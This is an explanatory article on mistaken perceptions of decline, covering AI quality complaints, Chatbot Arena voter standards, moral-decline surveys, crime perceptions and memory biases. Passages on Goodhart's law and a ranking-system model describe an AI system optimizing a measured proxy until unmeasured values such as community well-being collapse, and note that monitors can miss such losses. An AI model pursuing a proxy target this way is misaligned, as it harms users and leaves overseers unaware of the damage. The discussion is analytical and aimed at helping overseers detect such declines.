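# Illusions of Decline and False Alarms About Deteriorating Quality

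## What a report of decline claims and how it can be wrong

A report of decline is a claim that something is worse now than it was before. People make such claims about public services, medicines, manners and software. Some are true, and others come from an illusion of decline, a sincere belief that quality has fallen when it has stayed level or risen. True and illusory declines feel much the same to the person making the claim. The overseer, meaning whoever must judge whether a system is still good enough, has to tell them apart. This could be a regulator, a hospital board or a company that runs an AI model.

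In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, complained correctly that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes the company had made to its own products. Meanwhile, people were sharing a test result online as proof that the underlying model had lost ability, with accuracy down from 83.3% to 68.3%. But the first figure came from six tasks and the second from thirty, and the score had barely moved on the six tasks common to both runs (VentureBeat, 2026). The comparison was therefore almost worthless as evidence of decline. An overseer could have gone wrong either by trusting it and looking for a fault in the model, or by rejecting it and dismissing the users' valid complaints as well.

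### Three quantities in one comparison

The claim "It has got worse" depends on three things: the present level of quality, the past level as the speaker remembers it, and the speaker's standard of judgment. An error in any one of them can make the report false, even if the other two are sound.

A report of decline can be wrong about the present level of quality. Each user sees only some of a system's output, so four bad answers in a week may be bad luck. The tasks may also have changed. People ask an AI model different questions as they learn what it can do, and if the new questions are harder, the same model will fail more often.

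The past level is even harder to check, because few people keep records. Someone who compares the best results they remember from last year with this week's average ones will see a decline whether or not there was one. Written records help only if they cover the same things as the new measurement, and the six-task score misled people even though it was a written record.

The standard is the easiest of the three to forget. When what a judge counts as good changes, it can look exactly like a change in the thing judged. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found an example in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The data cover 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed.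 The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average share was 17.1%. Nearly all of the rise remained after controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the questions.

The explanation rests on a simple model of a vote. Each voter has a minimum standard for an acceptable answer and rejects both answers when even the better one falls short. If that standard rises, voters reject both answers more often, even though neither model has changed. Voters do not need a minimum standard to choose the better answer, which is consistent with the stronger model's share of decisive votes showing no trend in 2024. The voting data cannot be used to distinguish a higher standard from closer scrutiny of the same answers, but both are changes in the voters. Arena's voters chose to take part and are interested in comparing AI models, so the size of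 the drift may not be the same among the general public.

People can reasonably raise their standard for a tool when they need more from it. They may then be right that it is no longer good enough, even if it hasn't got worse. The remedy in that case is to improve the tool, whereas if it had got worse, the remedy would be to find what broke. For this reason, Chen and colleagues suggest that platforms publish two figures, one measured against a fixed standard and one against the current standard.

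All three errors can also occur in reverse and hide a real decline. A user who has forgotten how good the old version was, or who has come to expect little, will not notice it.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Either a decline has happened or it has not, and either someone reports one or nobody does. That gives four outcomes.

| | Someone reports a decline | Nobody reports a decline |
|---|---|---|
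| **Quality has declined** | Hit | Miss |
| **Quality has not declined** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A hit is a report of a real decline. A false alarm is a report or signal of decline when none has occurred. It need not involve an illusion or even a person, since an automated monitor can raise one. A correct rejection is the absence of any report or signal when there is no decline. A miss is a real decline that nobody notices, or that somebody notices but the overseer dismisses.

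A correct report of decline achieves nothing if the overseer who receives it doesn't act on it. A public inquiry examined grave failures of care at the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust in England. It found that patients and the public had complained but often nothing effective followed, partly because the trust was focused on targets and finances, according to a summary held by Oxfordshire County Council.

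An overseer cannot look up which row of the table applies and must decide how much evidence to demand before acting. That evidence, such as a count of complaints or a change in a score, varies in strength. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) calls the amount demanded the decision threshold and illustrates it with glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to go with high pressure inside the eye. In the paper's stylized figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either. A doctor who treats every reading of 30 or more as disease will raise false alarms for some healthy people and miss some sick ones. Lowering the cutoff to 20 catches more of the sick but also causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

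Detecting more real cases can mean raising many more false alarms. In one example of breast cancer screening, a doctor who acts whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5% detects 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 women without cancer. If the doctor acts at 2% instead, she detects 95 of every 100 cancers but wrongly flags 50 of every 100 women without cancer. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on the base rate, which is how common the condition is overall.

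An overseer who resolves to "take complaints more seriously" or to "stop overreacting" only moves the threshold for accepting a report of decline, and gets no better at telling real declines from spurious ones. To reduce both false alarms and missed declines, the overseer needs evidence that differs more between cases where quality fell and cases where it didn't.

Chen and colleagues looked at Arena votes on eighteen unchanged models, all with plenty of votes. Judged on its own record, each of seventeen showed a significant rise in rejections, so a platform that tracked them one by one would have concluded that seventeen models had got worse. The researchers then estimated how much harsher voters had become each month, using only pairs that did not include the model in question, and subtracted that amount. Three models still showed a significant rise. The subtraction removed fourteen false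 alarms without loosening the standard for a significant rise. A real decline in one model would have stayed visible, because the other models would not have shared it.

### Why an overseer needs human reports

Measurements cover only part of what people value in a system, so an overseer who relies on them and ignores complaints can miss a real decline, even though complaints can be wrong in all these ways. An unmeasured quality is something people value in a system that no current test or target records. A system can lose one while every measurement holds steady or improves.

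This is most likely when somebody is working to improve the numbers. A measured target is usually a proxy for something wider. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a proxy objective as one that reflects properties correlated with the intended behaviour but separable from it, and warns that optimizing hard for the proxy can weaken or break the correlation.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show the mechanism with a small model of a system that ranks posts for readers. Its designers value the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Readers' attention and page space are limited, so the model caps the sum of the attributes' squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement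 quality in the system's target.

Suppose the ranking starts with 5 on every attribute, which exactly uses up the limit. The total value is 20 and the measured score is 10. The system then raises the measured score as far as the limit allows, so revenue and engagement rise to about 7.07 each, and diversity and well-being fall to zero. Someone watching only the measured score would report a success, because it rose from 10 to about 14.1, even though the total value fell from 20 to about 14.1.

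The model's general result is that if the optimization settles, every attribute outside the target ends at its lowest possible level. This happens because, as long as any of an unmeasured attribute remains, the system can trade some of it for more of a measured one. The result depends on strong assumptions. The attributes must compete for a common resource, and the system must pursue its target without restraint, whereas most real organizations stop well short of that. The model also covers only targets that omit some attributes altogether. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) address this limitation in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They find conditions under which a ruinous target can exist even though it depends on every attribute people care about, but their result does not establish how often such targets occur.

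Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest that designers revise the target at regular intervals. Under further assumptions, this keeps the system improving, provided that the designers can see its whole state and that it does not change faster than they can react. In practice, no dashboard shows the whole state, and reports from users are one of the few ways an overseer can learn about what is missing.

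The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on audit in British universities. The English health service, for example, set a target of 18 weeks from referral to treatment. According to an investigation report from HSSIB, the national body that investigates patient safety, hospital eye clinics responded by putting newly referred patients ahead of those due for follow-up. But the eye patients at greatest risk of avoidable sight loss are those in follow-up for glaucoma.

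Eye doctors had been saying for some time that patients were losing their sight while they waited for delayed follow-up appointments, and a survey eventually confirmed it. The Royal College of Ophthalmologists (2017) explained that hospitals had no routine data on these delays, so they could not work out how many patients were suffering.

Measures of AI models have similar gaps. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test in which a model fixes faults in real software and an automatic grader checks each fix. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four people who maintain such software reviewed 296 AI-written fixes without knowing who or what had written them. The reviewers were inconsistent, accepting only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had adopted. Even with an adjustment for this, they would have rejected about half of the AI-written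 fixes that passed the automatic grader. They rejected some for untidy or nonstandard code, which the grader does not measure. The models could not revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would, so the study is weak evidence of what they could do at their best. But it does show that a new version could write messier code than the old one and keep the same score.

A monitor can also miss a decline because it tracks the wrong thing. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports experiments in which models lost accuracy within the first 20 turns of a conversation, while measures of the coherence and stability of their replies did not fall. The failing models' replies grew more and more alike but still read smoothly.

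Users do notice losses of this kind. Users of Apertus 1.0, an open AI language model, reported that its text broke down in long conversations, especially when they switched languages, which the developers' benchmarks had not measured. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the next version, the developers then added an automatic measure of repetition to their tests, which let them track the problem. Anthropic, too, did not at first reproduce what users were describing, either through its staff's own use of the product or in its tests.

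Some real losses will come to light only through witnesses whose memories are imperfect and whose standards change. An overseer therefore depends on these witnesses and has to work out how to use their reports without believing or dismissing them all.

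## The best-studied case: the belief that people are becoming less moral

The largest body of evidence on mistaken perceptions of decline concerns everyday morality, meaning how kindly and honestly people treat one another. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) used old and new surveys of some 12.5 million people to examine whether people believe morality is declining and whether it is. They concluded that the belief is very widespread and almost certainly mistaken. The evidence that people hold the belief is much stronger than the evidence that it is false.

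### How widely people believe it

The psychologists Mastroianni and Gilbert began by searching the archives of the main polling organizations for questions about whether other people's morality had changed. They found 177 that pollsters had asked representative samples of Americans between 1949 and 2019, with 220,772 respondents in all. On 84% of these questions, a majority said that morality had declined. Pollsters asked another 58 questions in 59 other nations between 1996 and 2007, with 354,120 respondents, and a majority saw decline on 86% of these questions.

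The American respondents did not think everything had gotten worse. For example, 59% said the treatment of African Americans had improved, and half said the same about gay people. They also reported more moral decline over longer periods than shorter ones, as you would expect if they believed morality was declining steadily.

Mastroianni and Gilbert also concluded that Americans had reported decline at the same rate for seventy years, because the year of a survey did not predict the share who saw decline, but this conclusion is less certain. The blog post *Bad to worse* (Just the Social Facts, 2026) objects that the 177 results come from more than 70 different questions and that the analysis makes no allowance for wording. A question about neighbours' helpfulness over 25 years and one about crime over eight years could draw different answers even in the same week. If pollsters changed their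 mix of questions over the decades, that could hide a real trend. When pollsters repeated a question in the same words about satisfaction with the country's direction in morals and ethics, answers became clearly more negative over time. Answers to another repeated question, on whether moral values are getting better or worse, showed no clear trend. The belief in decline is not new, but it may have grown stronger.

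The archived questions show how many people perceive a decline but not how large they think it is. To measure that, Mastroianni and Gilbert asked 698 Americans in 2020 to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at three dates, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.91 for people in 2000, 4.76 for people in 2010 and 4.39 for people in 2020. A separate group of 347 gave average ratings of 5.20 for people in the year the participants were born, 4.89 for the year they turned 20 and 4.28 for 2020. A third group, of 148, saw a decline even between 2016 and 2020, but that difference is not statistically significant if the analysis includes participants who failed attention and consistency checks.

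Older participants saw a larger total decline since their birth than younger ones did, but they were looking back over more years. When the researchers divided each person's perceived decline by that person's age, the yearly rate was the same for young and old. In this sample, with an average age of about 43, the rate was roughly 0.02 points a year. So the belief is not limited to older people. Conservatives saw more decline than liberals, but liberals saw it too.

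A further 319 people compared people's morality in 2005 and 2020 and again saw a decline, from 4.89 to 4.35. They also rated how people who were adults in both years had changed, and compared the youngest adults of 2020 with the oldest adults of 2005. Both comparisons helped to predict how much overall decline a participant saw. Participants apparently believed both that individuals had become worse and that worse people had replaced better ones.

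Other researchers have obtained similar ratings. *Replication of “The Illusion of Moral Decline” by Mastroianni & Gilbert* (Anderson, 2025), a student project, repeated the birth-year study with 86 people. Their ratings of morality fell 1.08 points between birth and the present, compared with 0.92 in the original. Handley-Miner and M. (2024), in *Are people less moral than they used to be*, questioned 533 people, who also perceived a decline within their own lifetimes. The two researchers acknowledged that their replication did not test whether the belief is false.

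### Asking "How is it now?" year after year

People asked "Is it worse than it was?" have to make the whole comparison themselves, and their answer doesn't show whether a mistake lies in their view of the present, their memory of the past or their standard. Pollsters can instead ask "How is it now?" and put the same question to a new sample some years later. Each respondent then judges only the present, and the researcher makes the comparison. This is the central idea of Mastroianni and Gilbert's fourth study. If morality has been falling for decades, people's ratings of the present should have fallen too. If the ratings have stayed level while most people in each survey say that things have got worse, the two main possibilities are that people are wrong about the change or that their standards have dropped as fast as their neighbours' conduct.

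Mastroianni and Gilbert found 107 survey questions about current morality that had been asked repeatedly, and that 4,483,136 Americans had answered between 1965 and 2020. Some were about people in general, such as whether most people try to be helpful. Others were about the respondent's own experience, such as being treated with respect the day before. Across these questions, the survey year accounted for less than 0.3% of the variation in answers on average, and almost always less than 1%. In 33 samples from other countries, with 7.4 million respondents, the average was below 0.2%.

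In his newsletter, Experimental History, Mastroianni illustrates the point with two questions that Gallup asks in the same survey. One is about the state of moral values today, and the other is about whether they are getting better or worse. The table gives results for selected years (Gallup 2026).

| May of | Moral values today are "poor" | Moral values are "getting worse" |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 40% | 67% |
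| 2008 | 44% | 81% |
| 2014 | 42% | 74% |
| 2020 | 40% | 68% |
| 2023 | 54% | 83% |
| 2024 | 49% | 81% |
| 2025 | 44% | 66% |
| 2026 | 56% | 80% |

In every survey from 2002 to 2020, between 64% and 82% of Americans said that moral values were getting worse. Yet the share who rated current moral values as poor was the same in 2020 as in 2002, after varying between 32% and 49%. If the majority had been right every year, ratings of current moral values should have fallen substantially.

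The years since 2020 fit the argument less neatly, because the share answering "poor" rose from 44% in 2025 to a record 56% in 2026. Everyday conduct is unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so much of the jump probably came from a change in the public's mood. Asking "How is it now?" avoids errors of memory, but the answers still depend on respondents' mood and standards.

In Gallup's polls, people also seem to confuse "worse" with "bad". In both 2024 and 2025, fewer people than the year before called moral values poor, yet most still said that values were getting worse. A reader of Experimental History suggested that people hear a question about change as a question about the present, and Mastroianni agreed that they don't distinguish strongly between the two. So people who tell an overseer that something has got worse may sometimes mean that it isn't good enough.

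### How a small R-squared can hide a large change

The 0.3% figure is an R-squared, the share of the variation in people's answers that the survey year accounts for. Mastroianni and Gilbert sensibly wanted a measure of the change's size, because with samples this large even a trivial change would be statistically significant. But R-squared measures how well the year predicts one person's answer. People disagree so much within any single year that the year predicts little, even when the average has moved a long way.

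The blogger Scott Alexander noticed the problem in *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. One of the 107 questions was about whether other people can be trusted. On a graph Alexander found, the share who said yes fell from about 45% to about 30% in roughly 50 years, but the R-squared listed for that question was .008. Alexander suspected that R-squared made a big effect look small, but he was unsure of the math.

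The suspicion was right. Suppose pollsters question the same number of people every year for 50 years, and the share answering yes falls in a straight line from 45% to 30%. Each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0.

- Over the whole period, 37.5% of answers are yes. The variance of the individual answers is therefore 0.375 × 0.625, or about 0.234.
- The yearly shares are spread evenly over a range of 0.15. The variance of an even spread is the square of its range divided by 12, so here it is 0.15² ÷ 12, or about 0.0019.
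- R-squared is the second variance divided by the first: 0.0019 ÷ 0.234, or about 0.008.

The year thus explains only 0.8% of the variance, even though the share of people who say yes fell by a third. If trust fell from 100% to zero over the period, the year would still explain only 33%. Using the fifty yearly percentages instead of individual answers would give an R-squared of 100% for either fall, because the percentages lie exactly on a line.

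An average R-squared of 0.3% leaves room for sizeable changes. On a yes-or-no question with roughly evenly split answers, it corresponds to a shift of about nine percentage points. R-squared also has no sign, so the average can't show whether most of the questions moved in the same direction. Mastroianni writes that some indicators rose a little, some fell a little and on average they didn't change. A list of the changes in percentage points, with their directions, would have shown this better.

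Mastroianni and Gilbert backed up the R-squared figures with a Bayesian test, which counted a trend as negligible if its most credible values all lay within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero. All but one of the trends met this standard. The limit is generous, equal to almost five percentage points in the trust example. If the test measures the change per year, trust could fall from 45% to zero within ten years and the trend would still count as negligible. If it instead measures the change per standard deviation of the survey years, the limit is much tighter, but the fall from 45% to 30% is still just within it, at 0.09 standard deviations.

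Mastroianni disputes that trust fell so far. In a reply to another reader of Experimental History, he said the earliest surveys were very noisy and any decline was "maybe a few percentage points at most". The listed R-squared suggests a larger fall. Under the simple assumptions above, a fall of fifteen points would give almost exactly the listed .008, while a fall of five points would give about .0009, roughly a ninth of that.

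### What the repeated questions cover

A second weakness is the period the questions cover. The surveys span fifty-five years, but by Alexander's count only one of the American series begins in the 1960s and three more in the 1970s. The overwhelming majority run from about 2000 to 2015. People who say that neighbours were kinder in the old days rarely mean the year 2000, and a slow decline might not show up in fifteen years of answers.

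This objection is weaker against the narrower claim about recent decades. Mastroianni and Gilbert's participants perceived a decline between 2000 and 2020, and their perceptions can be checked against many data series for most of that period.

Alexander also doubts that the older questions measure morality at all. The one that goes back to the 1960s is about whether there is any area within a mile of home where the respondent would be afraid to walk alone at night. *Perception and Reality* (Lopez and Graham, 2026) reports that 35% of Americans said yes in both 1968 and 2024, although the figure reached 48% in 1982. Yet Alexander says recorded violent crime is about 2.5 times as high now as in the 1960s. Some of that increase may come from changes in how readily victims go to the police and how the police keep records. Even so, the matching figures for 1968 and 2024 are weak evidence that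 nothing has changed.

One possible reason is that people adapt. People choose where to live partly to feel safe, and Alexander suggests that many Americans responded to the crime of the 1970s by moving to the suburbs. Because the question is about the area near the respondent's home, someone who felt safe walking in a city centre in 1965 and someone who feels safe in a suburb today give the same answer, even though the city has become more dangerous.

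Answers to the same question also changed little when violence fell. The rate of violent victimization, based on crimes people report to survey interviewers, dropped by about 70% between the 1990s and 2024. Over roughly the same period, the share of people afraid to walk at night fell only from 43% to 35%. Reports can therefore stay fairly steady when conditions improve as well as when they decline.

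Violent crime is an uncertain measure of morality. Alexander points out that the United States' imprisonment rate is now three to four times what it was in the 1960s. The crime rate could stay level even if people had become more inclined to violence, because the courts locked up more of those who acted on it.

### Changing words and the standards of one's youth

Mastroianni and Gilbert anticipate the objection that words change their meaning. In their example, Los Angeles residents call the traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022, but the later residents may mean much busier roads because they have grown used to more cars. In the same way, people might go on calling their neighbours "helpful" while expecting less and less help.

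They reply that most of the 107 questions are about specific behaviour. Pollsters asked, for instance, whether respondents had been assaulted or mugged in the past year, or had let a stranger go ahead of them in line. The meaning of "stranger" or "line" probably didn't change enough between 2010 and 2020 to hide a loss of kindness. This is a good answer for those questions, though people may overstate their own good deeds. But the four oldest series are about fear, crime and trust. The questions about specific acts of kindness are all more recent, so they cannot rule out a change of standards over the longer period.

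Alexander suggests instead that people judge the present by the standards of their youth. Someone born in 1940 may have learned that morality meant going to church, staying chaste until marriage and working hard. By 2020, church membership had fallen from 75% to 50%, and the share of people who had sex before marriage had risen from 20% to 75%. Such a person could remember the past accurately and truthfully say that people live up to those standards less than they used to. The disagreement would only be about which standards to apply. This would also explain why people date the decline from roughly the time of their own birth, which Mastroianni and Gilbert attribute to a mix of negative news and rosy memory.

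How much this matters depends on what people mean by moral decline. Mastroianni writes in Experimental History that they mostly mean things almost everyone considers bad, such as disrespect and lying. Polling gives this some support. Brenan and Willcoxon reported in *Record-High 50% of Americans Rate U.S. Moral Values as 'Poor'* that Americans in a 2022 Gallup survey most often named a lack of consideration for others as the main problem with the country's moral values. But people define moral behaviour differently. When YouGov offered Americans several definitions, 34% chose doing what leads to good outcomes for everyone, 25% chose following one's own conscience, 15% chose doing one's duty and 14% chose following the teachings of one's religion.

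Alexander later accepted, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 283*, that the ratings of how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people are had at least proved the point for people alive today. A paper limited to kindness and honesty in the current generation would have met most of his concerns. He still worried that the meaning of even "kind" can change. The biblical Abraham fed any guest who came to his door but also kept slaves. A Bronze Age Hebrew might think him kinder than people today, but most modern readers would disagree.

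### Beliefs about change set against a record

The dispute over standards matters less where researchers have a record of something they can define exactly. For example, they have spent decades running the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, in which players can cooperate for the good of the group or take advantage of the others. A team led by the psychologist Mingliang Yuan gathered the results and found that cooperation rose by about ten percentage points between 1956 and 2017. Mastroianni and Gilbert then explained the game to a new group of participants and offered them a bonus for estimating the change correctly. On average, participants guessed that cooperation had fallen by ten points.

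According to Mastroianni, they slightly overestimated how often players cooperate and still got the direction of change wrong, so their mistake was not just a low opinion of other people. Laboratory games are an unusual sample of human conduct, but here the belief and the record are both about how often players cooperate, which does not depend on what anybody means by "moral".

Beliefs about crime can be compared with data over a longer period. Since 1989, Gallup has asked Americans whether there is more or less crime in the country than a year ago. In the National Crime Victimization Survey, the government asks people about crimes they have suffered, including those the police never heard about. Lopez and Graham found that in every year of Gallup polling through 2024 except 2000 and 2001, more than half of respondents said crime had risen. Violent victimization fell from about 80 per 1,000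 people in the 1990s to 23.3 in 2024. Between 2005 and 2024, when crime rates fell in nearly every year, an average of 69% said crime had risen.

The public was sometimes right that crime was rising. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports that violent victimization was higher in 2024 than in 2020, when the rate was 16.4 per 1,000. The homicide rate rose by 31% between 2019 and 2020, and 78% of Americans said in 2020 that crime was up. The share who saw a rise also fell as crime fell, from 89% in 1992 to a low of 42% in 2001. Changes in this share therefore provide some information about crime trends, although the fact that a majority sees a rise provides very little.

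But the size of the majority can also change for reasons unrelated to crime. In 2025 the police-recorded violent crime rate fell from 362.9 to 327.6 per 100,000 people (WYDaily, 2026). This was the largest one-year drop since the FBI's estimates began in 1936 (HSToday, *FBI Releases 2025 Crime Data Showing Sharp Drop in Violent Offenses*). Yet in a Gallup poll that October, 49% of Americans still said that crime had increased (Semafor, *Fewer Americans say crime is a major problem, poll finds*, 2025).

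That was fifteen points lower than in 2024, and in November 2026 the share fell again, to 46%. The figures for each party suggest that these drops reflected the change in the president's party rather than Americans noticing the improvement. Asher (2026), in *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality*, reports that the share of Republicans who saw a rise dropped from 90% in 2024 to 35% in 2026, while among Democrats it went up from 29% to 45%. The Marshall Project (2025) describes the same pattern under earlier presidents, with Republicans more likely to believe crime was rising under Obama and Biden, and Democrats more likely to believe it under Bush and Trump.

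Lopez and Graham's analysis of individual answers from 2009 to 2021 supports the same conclusion. After adjusting for local crime rates, personal characteristics and other factors, they found that people who approved of the president had 55% lower odds of saying that national crime was up. Party membership made no significant difference once the model included approval and the other factors. They caution that the influence could run in either direction, since some people may approve of a president because they think crime is falling.

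### What survives the criticism

The perception of decline is a poor guide to whether decline has occurred. In nearly every year, most Americans said that crime was rising, whether it was or not, so no one could have identified the years when it rose from majority opinion alone. People were also willing to bet that cooperation had declined when it had increased. None of Alexander's objections makes the perception a reliable measure of decline. If people are judging by the standards of their youth, we can learn something about those standards from their answers, but not whether anyone has become less kind.

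The claim that morality has not declined is less secure. The repeated questions on specific behaviour are reasonable evidence that kindness and honesty have changed little since about 2000, though they would be more convincing if each trend were properly reported in percentage points. For the decades before that, the case rests on a handful of questions about fear, crime and trust, and no series in the collection shows how often Americans in the 1950s let a stranger go ahead of them in line. Fear stayed nearly level during a large recorded rise in violence, and trust appears to have fallen.

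## Why a steady level can look like a fall

People can think something has declined when it has stayed level because of what they notice, what they remember, how they judge or how quickly they reach a conclusion. Psychologists have tested several such explanations, and more than one can apply to the same person at once. Each tends to produce a different pattern in what people report, which gives an overseer some idea of what to check.

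### Biased exposure and biased memory

Mastroianni and Gilbert explain the belief in moral decline by combining two well-established biases. The media supply plenty of bad news about other people, and people pay more attention to it than to good news, so the present looks bad. As time passes, people are more likely to forget bad events than good ones, or to misremember them as good. The bad events they do recall lose more emotional force than the good ones do. The past therefore looks better than it did at the time.

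Suppose that 10 good and 10 bad things happen in a town every year. A resident hears about each one once, except for five of the bad ones, which the resident hears about twice, first from a neighbour and then on the news. That makes 10 good reports and 15 bad ones, so the current year looks 40% good. A few years later, the resident remembers 8 of the good reports and 6 of the bad ones, so the same year now looks 57% good. Because past years look better than the current one, the town always seems to this resident to have got worse, though the mix of good and bad events is the same every year.

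The apparent decline in this example comes mostly from biased memory. If the resident forgot good and bad encounters at the same rate, the remembered year would also look 40% good, and there would be no apparent decline. Biased memory can produce an apparent decline even without biased exposure. With 10 good and 10 bad encounters and the same rates of forgetting, the present would look 50% good and the past 67%. Biased exposure makes the present look worse and leaves more bad encounters to forget.

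Mastroianni and Gilbert drew two predictions from their mathematical model of these biases. The apparent decline should shrink, vanish or reverse when people think about those they know well, because most of what they see of their friends and family is good. The same should happen when people think about times before they were born, because they have no memories of those times.

Whether the apparent decline can reverse completely depends on how people add up what they know. Suppose the resident has 20 good encounters with friends and 5 bad ones, and later recalls 16 of the good and 2 of the bad. If the resident judges by the share of good encounters, friends score 80% now and 89% in memory, which is still an apparent decline, though a smaller one. No mix of encounters can reverse it as long as bad memories fade faster than good ones. But if the resident subtracts the bad encounters from the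 good, friends score 15 now and 14 in memory, a slight improvement, while the town scores −5 now and +2 in memory.

To test the first prediction, Mastroianni and Gilbert asked 283 people to compare 2005 with 2020. Participants rated people in general 0.36 points lower in 2020. They thought that individuals who were adults in both years had become slightly worse, by 0.15 points, but that those they knew in both years had improved by 0.23 points. The results fit the prediction less well when participants compared younger people who had entered their lives since 2005 with older people who had left. The 145 participants who made this comparison still rated the newcomers lower, though the difference was smaller than for people in general.

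The second test, with 387 people in 2021, covered five dates.

| Date | Average rating of people's morality |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the participant's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before birth | 5.14 |
| Year of birth | 5.13 |
| Year the participant turned 20 | 4.96 |
| 2021 | 4.27 |

Participants saw no decline before they were born and a marked one afterwards, as the model predicts.

Both results have other possible explanations. The first could arise because people choose their friends, drop those who treat them badly and think well of those they like. Alexander's idea that people judge by the standards of their youth would also explain the second. The birth-year results are also a slight problem for the memory half of the theory. If rosy memories raise people's opinion of the past, people should rate the years they remember above those they know nothing about, but the three highest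 ratings are for years that nobody in the study could remember. The theory can explain this only if people assume that unfamiliar times were good.

Mastroianni and Gilbert acknowledge that the two studies do not show what caused the illusion. They consider their model a viable explanation and expect the illusion to have several causes.

When biased exposure causes someone to report a decline, they may say that things in general have got worse but have few complaints about their own recent experience. Someone who has read fifty posts about an AI model's mistakes has seen far more failures than they would have seen in their own work. An overseer can compare the person's general claim with a random sample of their own cases.

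### Remembering the past as better than it was

Memory can mislead even without an excess of bad news. In 1997 Terence Mitchell, Leigh Thompson and colleagues published three studies of people before, during and after a trip to Europe, a Thanksgiving holiday and a three-week bicycle tour of California. People expected to enjoy these events more than they did, and afterwards they remembered them as better than they had been. Psychologists call this bias in memory rosy retrospection.

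People look forward to holidays and like to tell stories about them, so the holiday studies are weaker evidence about how people remember a routine service. But they suggest that a new version of a product can disappoint people both when they compare it with what they hoped for and when they compare it with their memory of the old one.

Rosy retrospection can occur even when people remember the facts, because unpleasant feelings fade faster than pleasant ones. A user may remember that the old version often crashed but no longer feel the annoyance, while today's crash is still annoying. The user may then say that the new version is worse even when it crashes no more often.

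People can also misjudge the past by remembering only the best of it. The psychologist Carey Morewedge argued in 2013 that exceptionally good experiences come to mind most easily and that people treat them as typical.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose the quality of a system's answers follows a bell curve that never changes, and a user remembers the best of twenty old answers as typical. On average, the best of twenty is almost 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Only about one new answer in thirty would be as good, so the user would be disappointed nearly every time.

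A user who reports a decline tends to mention a few excellent old results and no ordinary ones. Asking them to try harder to remember won't help much, because they have forgotten the ordinary ones. The overseer needs a sample of old outputs that nobody selected for quality.

### Standards that shift as problems become rarer

Even someone who remembers the past perfectly can misjudge a trend if their standard for judging it changes. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people widen a category when examples of it become rarer. In the first of their seven studies, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For one group, the share of dots from the blue half of the range stayed at 50%. For the other, it was 50% for the first 200 dots and then fell in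 steps to 6%. The first group judged the same colours alike at the beginning and the end, but the second came to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

The effect was hard to prevent. It appeared even when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, and when the change was sudden. It also appeared when they told students to be consistent and offered $10 to each of the five most consistent. The statistical estimates suggest that the money reduced the shift by roughly a third, while the instruction alone did not reduce it.

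Levari and colleagues found the same pattern in more complex judgments. In one study, 48 students looked at computer-generated faces and decided who was a threat. In another, 84 students acted as an ethics committee and approved or rejected 240 proposed experiments. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching.

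One explanation is range-frequency theory. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes it as the idea that people judge an item partly by its position between the extremes they have seen and partly by its rank among the other items. Suppose the quality of a system's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 100. An answer that scores 55 is 55% of the way up the range and better than 55% of the other answers. A judge who weights the two equally values it at 0.55, and passes it if the pass mark is 0.5.

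Now suppose the system improves, so that only 6% of answers score below 50 and the rest are spread evenly between 50 and 100. The answer that scores 55 is still 55% of the way up the range, but it is now better than only about 15% of the others. Its value drops to 0.35, so the judge fails it. The judge now fails 35% of all answers, down from 50%, but the share of answers that score below 50 has fallen much further, from 50% to 6%.

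In this example, the shifting standard hides most of an improvement but does not turn it into a decline. The students who saw a steady mix of dots did not change their standard, so this mechanism alone should not make people think that an unchanging system has got worse. It could if they also used better systems, because they would see fewer bad answers overall and so start to count more answers as bad. This may have happened to Chen and colleagues' Arena voters, who judged pairs of unchanged models more harshly while newer models appeared, but the voting data cannot confirm it.

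The standard can also shift in a way that makes people miss a real decline. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, students became less willing to call a dot blue. By the same logic, people who see failures more often may stop counting the milder ones, which would make a real decline look smaller than it is.

It is sometimes sensible to change a standard. In the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard researchers may have answer to why you're never satisfied* (2018), Gilbert gives the example of an emergency room full of gunshot victims, where a patient with a broken arm has to wait. On a quiet day, the same patient should be seen sooner. But what counts as a tumour should not depend on how many tumours the radiologist has seen that week.

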